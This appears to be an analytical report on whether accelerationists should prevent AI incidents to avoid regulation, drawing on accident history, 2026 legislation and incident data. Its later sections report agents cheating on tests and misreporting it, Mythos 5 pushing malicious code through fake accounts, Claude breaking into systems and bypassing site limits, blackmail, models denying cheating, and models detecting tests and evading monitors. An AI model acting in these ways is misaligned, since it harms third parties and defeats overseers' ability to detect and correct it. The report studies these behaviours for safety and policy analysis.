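A small accident could be useful if it leads to rules that prevent a large one. Elmore says people on her own side have told her many times that they "just have to hope for warning shots". On this view, an accelerator who prevents minor accidents but leaves the deeper danger in place makes everyone less safe. The joke post compared near-term safety work to equipping a car for rough ground so it can drive more smoothly off a cliff.

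Elmore finds it callous to hope for a disaster, and she doubts that one would have the desired effect. She argues that people recognise an event as a warning only if they already understand what it means, so advocates have to do the same persuading whether or not a disaster comes. *Explaining the Joke* similarly argues that the public's reaction depends on the explanations and policies that people have prepared beforehand.

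The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on Elmore's essay, goes further. Gwern argues that people have to infer that an event was a warning shot, because by definition nothing very bad happened. The same event can look like a narrow escape to one person and a minor bug that engineers have already fixed to another. Investigators of plane crashes and industrial accidents often find a series of earlier near misses that everyone had learned to ignore.

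Gwern's point weakens the hope that small incidents will save people, and it equally weakens the argument that accelerators should prevent incidents to avoid regulation. If people get used to near misses, incidents may not bring harsh regulation, so accelerators have less reason to prevent them. The argument is strongest if the public ignores a few incidents and then reacts suddenly to a worse one, because accelerators would have little warning of the crackdown.

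Another commenter thinks accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study real failures in detail, as aircraft investigators do. If so, small incidents would be useful even if they had no political effect, though people outside the company would benefit only if the developer reported them.

### People who want the regulation

Many safety advocates want strict regulation. *Explaining the Joke* warns that delay makes it harder to achieve, because AI will become part of the economy and more businesses will depend on its continued development. The paper compares this to fossil fuels, which nobody could now switch off without enormous disruption. On this view, an accelerator who slows down to prevent a crackdown may be preventing regulation the world needs.

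The argument also gives accelerators a reason to slow down only enough to keep the public calm. Suppose a six-month delay would prevent embarrassing break-ins by AI agents, but researchers need three years to learn whether models have hidden aims. An accelerator following this argument would support only the six-month delay. The danger that most worries safety advocates might cause no visible incidents until it was too late to respond.

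People who want AI regulation may still not want what an alarmed legislature would pass. The LessWrong post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues that regulation will almost certainly be misdirected and will reduce effective safety work. Bostrom warns, more mildly, that calls for a pause could produce "safety theater", in which companies complete paperwork while the real risks remain. Supporters of PauseAI have some reason to agree, since *Explaining the Joke* also predicts that policy made in a crisis will be poor.

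Accelerators and their strongest critics can therefore both want governments to prepare rules before the next serious incident. An accelerator hopes the rules will be light enough to let development continue, while PauseAI wants a plan ready so that governments can stop development when the public demands action.

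## How governments have reacted to AI incidents and to earlier accidents

Accelerators have a political reason to prevent incidents only if incidents lead to harsh rules. Political scientists have studied this link in other fields since the 1980s. They find that accidents often draw attention to a problem, but the attention leads to new policy much less reliably.

### Research on focusing events

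John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. In his theory, policy changes when people have noticed a problem, someone has already worked out a solution, and the political mood is favourable. A disaster gets the problem noticed and may make the mood more favourable, but someone still needs to have a solution ready.

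In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied focusing events using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. Interest groups then compete, some trying to widen the debate and others to contain it.

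*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reviews the later research. Many disasters do not mobilise people enough to change the agenda, and a single event seldom opens an opportunity for new policy. More often, experience builds up over several events. An event tends to have more influence if it is severe and seems to come without warning. Its influence also depends on how people explain it and on existing agencies and laws.

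The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract intense attention, but they often lead to no new law, because each side promotes its own account of the problem. Even when a law passes, it may only increase funding for existing programmes. The opportunity to pass a law usually lasts no longer than public and press attention.

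The Hugging Face attack fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, it revealed possible future harm, and officials and the public learned of it within days. But the damage was modest, so based on this research, the attack alone should have had a limited effect. The similar cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed afterwards may matter more, because they make the attack look like part of a pattern.

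### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the two million people nearby received an average dose of 1 millirem, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Studies found no detectable effects on their health.

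The regulator still reacted strongly. It stopped granting operating licences to new plants, permanently tightened its rules on plant design, operator training and emergency planning, and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. But the complete stop was short. According to the NRC's own history, the pause on fuel loading and low-power testing ended in February 1980. The first new full-power licence followed in August, and more than 40 other reactors received one over the next nine years.

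Orders for American reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, though many people blame the accident for ending nuclear construction in the United States. Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978 and none in 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* argues instead that the new rules after the accident raised costs sharply and stopped new construction for most of three decades.

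The same researchers set out the other causes in a blog post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011). Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only around 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities aim for 15–20% more generating capacity than they need at peak times, and from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was disastrous for plants that took a decade to build. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in that period.

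The other 60% of cancellations came after the Three Mile Island accident, and some of them might not have happened without it. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed reactors already under construction. The GAO, Congress's audit office, attributes more than 100 cancellations to a series of events that began with the 1973–74 recession and culminated in Three Mile Island. The accident probably deepened and prolonged a decline that had started years earlier, so nuclear power is a weaker warning for people who want to accelerate AI than the joke post on LessWrong suggested.

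One of the new safety rules, though fairly modest, gave opponents a way to block a whole plant. It required utilities to plan how to evacuate everyone within ten miles of a reactor, and they needed help from state and local governments to do so. New York's government refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to operate it. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across its border, but the NRC changed its rules and licensed the plant in 1990.

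### The Cruise accident, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the department, Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this account. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. It later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business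 in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

California did not extend the punishment to Waymo, Cruise's main competitor. In March 2024 the state let Waymo expand to Los Angeles, and a year later the company was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. The accident destroyed Cruise's business but did not stop the technology. Cruise might have kept its permits, or recovered them sooner, if officials had trusted its account, which supports the view that concealing an incident can do more political damage than the incident itself.

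### The Grand Canyon collision, 1956

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Air traffic controllers did not track aircraft across much of the country, so the pilots had to see and avoid each other. The government spent more on radar and controllers, and in 1957 a presidential adviser, Edward Curtis, recommended a single independent aviation agency. In April 1958 an airliner and an Air Force jet collided near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and in May another airliner collided with a military jet over Maryland. Congress then passed the Federal Aviation Act, which President Eisenhower signed on 23 August 1958.

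This sequence closely fits the research on focusing events. The law came nearly 26 months after the first disaster, once further accidents had added to the pressure and officials had a solution ready.

The act created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration and made it responsible for safety rules and for civil and military air traffic. The act did not ration flights. American airlines carried about 60 million passengers in 1960 and about 170 million in 1970. Jet aircraft and rising incomes explain much of this growth, but the law didn't prevent it. The restrictions on new airlines that Erickson's column describes came from a separate system of economic regulation that began in 1938.

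| | Grand Canyon, 1956 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Cruise, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 128 deaths | No detectable health effects | One serious injury |
| Main response | A new federal agency | A licensing pause and permanently stricter rules | Suspension of one company's permits |
| Time until the response | 26 months for the law | Pause soon after the accident | 22 days |
| Industry afterwards | Passenger numbers nearly tripled in the 1960s | More than 40 reactors opened, but utilities ordered no new ones for decades | Cruise closed and Waymo expanded |

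The deadliest accident led to the rules that best suited a growing industry. Governments responded fastest where officials could already withhold permission. The NRC and California could act without new legislation, but creating an aviation agency required an act of Congress.

Frontier AI is closer to aviation in 1956 because no American agency licenses the models, so a lasting federal crackdown would probably need a new law. Accelerators therefore face a tradeoff over the safety gates Amodei proposes. The gates would give officials the power to act quickly after an incident, which might make a crackdown more likely, but they would also let officials stop one careless company without stopping its competitors, as California did.

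These three famous cases show that strong reactions to accidents can take very different forms. They are not evidence of how often accidents lead to harsh rules, because people mostly remember the accidents that had consequences.

### Bills in Congress after the July attack

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress within two days of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as following the "unprecedented" incident. Work on it had probably begun earlier, since two days is very little time to write such a bill.

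Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and developers that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

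The bill probably wouldn't have covered the July attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing, where this one began, and applies only to systems a company offers to others. OpenAI had not released the model involved. This is some evidence that lawmakers write poorly targeted rules when they react quickly, although the problem here was a large gap in coverage rather than excessive harshness.

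The FRONTIER Act was also introduced in July. Its sponsors, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, began drafting it in April, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. The sponsors published a draft in June. A new capability seems to have prompted the bill, and this supports Leicht's view that a sudden advance can alarm lawmakers without an accident.

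As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reports that she had not yet published new bill text. Supporters of faster AI development might welcome the original version, since one federal standard could be easier to meet than 50 state standards.

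Neither bill has passed. Lieu's is still in committee and, according to Parekh, attracted too little interest to advance. In September the chairman of the House committee responsible for technology said a vote on AI legislation would probably have to wait until 2027. Lieu still wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members take their seats in January.

### Coxon's resignation and Trump's rejection of a slowdown

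In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* quotes him as saying that under the most aggressive scenarios "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after he left. The surge followed a public warning from an insider, without any new accident.

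On 12 September, Amodei published his essay on pacing, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had endorsed its general direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, some executives already accept that restraint now prevents harsher rules later. They may also be worried about the danger itself, as Altman and Amodei both say they are.

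President Trump rejected the idea immediately. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen. The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and described efforts to limit AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

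Leicht had doubted that fear of China would stop an alarmed government from restricting AI, but Trump has so far used China as a reason to refuse. Still, he has not opposed all control. Two weeks after calling the risk a hoax, he signed the voluntary White House accord with six executives. The ABC News report also mentions that the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and describes the ban as part of the company's poor relationship with the administration. An executive order or a security designation can therefore restrict one company without action by Congress.

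### Data-centre bans

The strictest measures have concerned data-centre construction. A video published with Baeza Garcia's article on 23 July discusses New York governor Kathy Hochul's one-year ban on building AI data centres. The ban became news within days of the disclosure, so the attack is unlikely to have caused it. In December 2025, long before the attack, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium on new data centres. In September 2026 he went further, proposing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

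A *New York Times* poll cited by Parekh found that 61% of likely voters opposed building the data centres that power AI. People object partly because of the electricity and water data centres use, which is unrelated to whether a model escapes a test. New York's ban suggests that the data-centre bans IFP fears can happen without an AI incident, and better safeguards at OpenAI would not have prevented it. A limit on compute might reduce some of the pressure for bans, but only if it led companies to build fewer data centres.

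### The European Union and the November appeals

The European Union already had the most comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, but had proposed it before ChatGPT existed and adopted it in 2024. Parekh reports that the act largely exempts research and testing before release in Europe, so it was unclear whether it covered the July attack. The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gathered senior officials on 4 September to discuss AI. Her commissioners have since debated tougher rules, but they worry about the economic cost if no other country follows. They had reached no decision by late September, and the EU had meanwhile delayed some of the act's main rules for high-risk uses.

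Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies made broader promises on 9 November, when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

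On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that people must always control AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He was mainly concerned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and incident disclosure during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

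| Action in 2026 | Legal force by early December | Connection to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | None yet; would be binding | Followed the July disclosure by two days |
| FRONTIER Act | None yet; would be binding | Drafting began before the attack, after the warning about Mythos |
| New York's construction ban | Binding for a year | None reported |
| Sanders's pause proposal | None; would be binding | Aimed at future superintelligence |
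| White House accord | Voluntary | Asks companies to prevent unintended hacking |
| EU debate on tougher rules | No new rules; the AI Act already binds companies | The attack exposed a gap in the act |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Promises alerts about serious incidents in general |
| Guterres's appeal | None | Concerns AI risks in general |
| Burnham's proposal | None yet | Mainly concerns self-improving AI; would include incident disclosure |

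### Other causes of the public reaction

The timing suggests that the July attack alone did not create the political pressure. Seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the rush of statements on 12 September. Coxon resigned shortly before those statements, and the midterm elections were less than two months away. Berkowitz writes that legislators had suddenly realised they could win support by cracking down on AI, and that some were begging the House Speaker to keep Congress in session.

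The attack still contributed indirectly, because it was one of Amodei's two main reasons for wanting to slow down. Without it, he might have written his essay differently or later. This makes it hard to separate the incident's effect from that of the people who interpreted it. As Birkland found in other fields, an event gives organised groups something to argue about, and its effect depends partly on who argues best.

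Polls show the public was uneasy about AI long before July. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all the increase came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Another Pew survey, published in April 2025, found that 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

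The September 2026 poll in which 61% opposed data centres used a different question, so it can't be used to measure how far the attack changed people's minds. The effect of Three Mile Island is clearer. According to the NRC, a survey after that accident found for the first time that more people opposed building new reactors than supported it, although most did not want to close the existing ones. After Chernobyl in 1986, 78% opposed building more. A large majority already wanted rules for AI, so an incident had less room to change opinion. It could still make people care more about the issue, and this might matter more to politicians than a small rise in support.

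### How far the record supports the fear of harsh law

The evidence partly supports the accelerators' worry. Almost immediately after the July attack, legislators introduced a bill to let the government shut down AI systems, and the attack helped persuade leading executives to ask for restraint. But more than four months later, it had not led to any new binding federal restriction on frontier models. Most measures governments agreed to were voluntary, and the clearest binding ban applied to data centres.

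The fact that no law has passed yet is only weak evidence that none will. Suppose someone in July gave the attack a 50% chance of eventually leading to a crackdown, and expected any crackdown to take 26 months on average, as the aviation law did. If the monthly chance were constant, about 16% of such crackdowns would arrive within the first four and a half months (1 − e^(−4.5/26)). Having seen none, that person should lower the estimate only to about 46%. It should fall further if public attention fades, because the opportunity for new policy usually ends when attention does.

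Politics could change the result in either direction. Democrats will control the House from January, with Lieu as the fourth-ranking member of their leadership. But until January 2029, a federal law will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A more harmful incident might change his mind, and the July attack is weak evidence of how he would react to one. The Three Mile Island pause shows that a frightened government can stop an industry even when an accident has killed no one, but the NRC already had the authority to impose that pause.

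US states may act sooner. California's proposed cap on research compute, SB 27, would restrict frontier development more directly than any of the international declarations if it passed. Its sponsors introduced it after Coxon's resignation, the companies' appeals and an election, so nobody could attribute it to the July attack alone. Someone who favours faster AI development and wants to avoid such laws has good reason to prevent incidents, but this is unlikely to satisfy voters who object to data centres or fear for their jobs.

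## Whether slowing down or safety work does more to prevent incidents

A company or government that wants fewer AI incidents can slow development, do more safety work, or combine the two. The options are easier to compare if the expected harm is split into three factors:

expected harm = number of tasks × misbehaviour per task × harm per case

Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million tasks in a month, misbehave in one task in 100,000, and do $50,000 of damage each time. That makes 100 cases and $5 million of damage. Halving the number of tasks, the rate of misbehaviour, or the damage per case would halve the total. An attempt counts as misbehaviour here even if someone stops it, so a monitor that blocks a break-in lowers the damage per case but not the rate of misbehaviour.

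An average can hide a very bad incident. If 999 incidents cause $10,000 of damage each and one causes $1 billion, that one accounts for 99% of the damage. People who fear a catastrophe therefore care most about how bad the worst incidents could be. People who want to speed up AI development and fear regulation also have to care about how many incidents the public hears about.

### What each measure changes

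| Measure | Number of tasks | Misbehaviour per task | Harm per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or capability limit | Can keep growing with existing models | Developers get time to reduce it | Stops rising with capability |
| Compute reserved for customers | Rises for customers, falls in research | Developers get time to reduce it | Rises more slowly |
| Waiting period before models do AI research | Falls inside the company | Developers get time to find faults | Untested models cannot affect their successors |
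| Safety gate | Falls until the developer meets the standard | Falls if the standard requires it | Falls if the standard requires better security |
| Alignment training | No direct effect | Falls | May fall |
| Monitoring | No direct effect | Little effect | Falls if the monitor blocks actions in time |
| Containment | No direct effect | Little effect | Falls, because agents can reach less |

Slowing development mainly keeps the harm per case from rising as quickly. Amodei's fear of a more capable swarm of agents is about harm per case. A slowdown does not fix the models people already use.

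Even a complete halt would not keep the harm per case at today's level. Potential harm also grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its work, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. If companies put existing models in charge of power grids during a halt, a failure could do much more damage than it would now.

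### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests

Some models misbehave far more often than others, which suggests that developers have a lot of control over the rate. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and on 1 December 2026 it began publishing the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The cheating test covers 20 models, and Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

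In the tests described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

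The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

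In Gray Swan's comparison, the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Even between Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, both recent models from leading companies, there was a tenfold difference. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Such models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so greater ability doesn't automatically bring more cheating. But Gray Swan did not match the models by ability or measure how much safety work went into each, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to safety work.

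Cheating in a test is not a real-world incident, and ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the scenarios do. An average can also hide frequent cheating in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. Still, cheating may be a sign of worse problems. InternetUA mentions an August study in which Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

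### Reducing misbehaviour in the same models

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an experiment by the security company Dreadnode, avoids the problem of comparing unequal models by testing the same 22 models under three sets of instructions. Each model attempted the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under each set, for a total of 1,518 runs. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

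Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating by about three-quarters with no change in capability, and it takes almost no effort. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. Such probing could do more damage on a real network, so the harm per case may have risen as the rate fell.

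Developers have also reduced known faults while making models more capable. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios in one set of tests, The Jerusalem Post reports. Anthropic says it has completely removed this behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It has since documented other faults, such as agents altering records or hiding a change to code. Safety work can evidently remove a fault once researchers know about it. The case for slowing down is stronger if new faults appear faster than researchers can find them.

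### An attack on a real software project

AISI's tests provide some of the best evidence that safety work is struggling to keep up. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and nobody was harmed.

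Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5 (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other models accounted for one in 79 runs (about 1.3%). The conditions were also riskier than ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally released models.

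One possible excuse is that the model thought its targets were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the challenge in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The investigation found similar results in other companies' models.

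This is a problem for monitoring as well as alignment, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the false excuse there. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model appears to treat the situation as a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often recognise tests too. If models behave well only when they notice a test, safety work may be lowering the measured rate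 without changing the real one. Asking the models may not help, since *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI caught all five models it tested in July cheating, and that most of them denied it.

A new generation can also misbehave more than the last. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). About two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. The two tests are too different to show that OpenAI fixed the problem, but the results suggest that misbehaviour doesn't rise or fall steadily with capability.

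### Why monitoring is getting harder

Monitoring is meant to catch misbehavior that alignment training fails to prevent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the AISI team expected.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when researchers ask them to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

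A small decline in monitoring can greatly increase the number of harmful actions that get through. If a monitor's catch rate falls from 99% to 95%, the share it misses rises from 1% to 5%, so five times as many harmful actions get through even if the agents misbehave no more often.

This is good evidence that monitoring is becoming less effective at the present speed of development, but a company that paused for a year without improving its monitors would have the same problem with its next model. Limiting pretraining might help more directly, because OpenAI found a link between better pretraining and unwritten reasoning.

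### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Most misbehaviour is less dramatic than an attack on a software project. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
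- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it reported earlier. But IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted the White House to issue a directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. Someone who favors faster AI development and wants to avoid regulation therefore has some reason to prevent minor cases too.

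Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It had already built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Neither measure required Anthropic to slow down training.

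### How often serious cases happen

A list of incidents doesn't show how common they are without the total number of tasks, which companies seldom publish. Anthropic published a similar figure in September, when it examined Claude's four break-ins at other organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, which found no other case as serious. That implies a rate of about one in 120 million transcripts.

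But many of those transcripts may have given Claude no chance to break in anywhere. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three of the cases, or about one in 47,000. In AISI's challenge, where the agents did have access, ten of the 122 runs went wrong, or about one in 12. The rate in ordinary use depends on how often agents have similar access and similar tasks.

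The first search also missed a batch of transcripts containing the fourth case, a break-in from January. Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering records to share with METR. If a company can take seven months to notice a break-in by its own model, counts of recent incidents are probably too low.

### Incidents that begin in testing

The Hugging Face attack, the AISI incident and Claude's four break-ins all happened during cybersecurity tests, so limits on releasing models would not have stopped them. Such limits might even lead to more such incidents if companies used the delay to run more tests. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

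Better engineering could have prevented many of these incidents at any speed of development. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. A cap on research compute would have helped only if it had kept Anthropic from building models capable of breaking into real-world systems.

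Safety testing can itself cause incidents. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October, agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the site and impersonated Epoch AI staff while another organisation was evaluating the agents' alignment. They obtained no private data. More testing means running agents on more tasks, so a company that expands its safety work also needs to improve its containment.

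AISI combined a pause with safety work after its own incident. It stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most testing about two months later (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The pause prevented further incidents while staff made these changes, and AISI knew what it had to fix before restarting. A pause in frontier development would be harder to end because nobody has a complete list of what needs fixing.

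The known cases may also overstate the share of incidents that happen in testing. Developers record their tests and can search the transcripts, while a customer may never notice that an agent took a forbidden shortcut.

### How wider use can cancel a safety improvement

Rules that reserve compute for customers would slow capabilities research, but they would also increase the number of tasks agents do. This table uses invented numbers to show what happens if safety work cuts the misbehaviour rate fivefold while use grows.

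| Situation | Tasks a month | Misbehaviour rate | Cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Safer model, same use | 100 million | 1 in 500,000 | 200 |
| Safer model, 3.5 times the use | 350 million | 1 in 500,000 | 700 |
| Safer model, 5 times the use | 500 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Safer model, 10 times the use | 1 billion | 1 in 500,000 | 2,000 |

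A fivefold increase in use cancels the fivefold improvement. The middle row roughly matches a company that raises its customers' share of compute from 20% to 70%. The number of tasks could grow faster than the compute, because engineers keep finding ways to run models with less compute.

At this scale, even very low rates produce many cases. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get around a restriction in less than 0.01% of responses. At exactly 0.01%, a billion responses would include 100,000 attempts, although many might be as minor as using a link shortener.

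Serving customers may still be safer than the research it replaces. Customers' agents normally run with safeguards that are switched off in cybersecurity tests, and they have no access to the company's next model. Moving compute to customers could therefore produce more incidents but make the worst ones less harmful. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe should prefer that, but someone who wants faster AI development and fears a public backlash might not, because customers' incidents are harder to keep out of the news.

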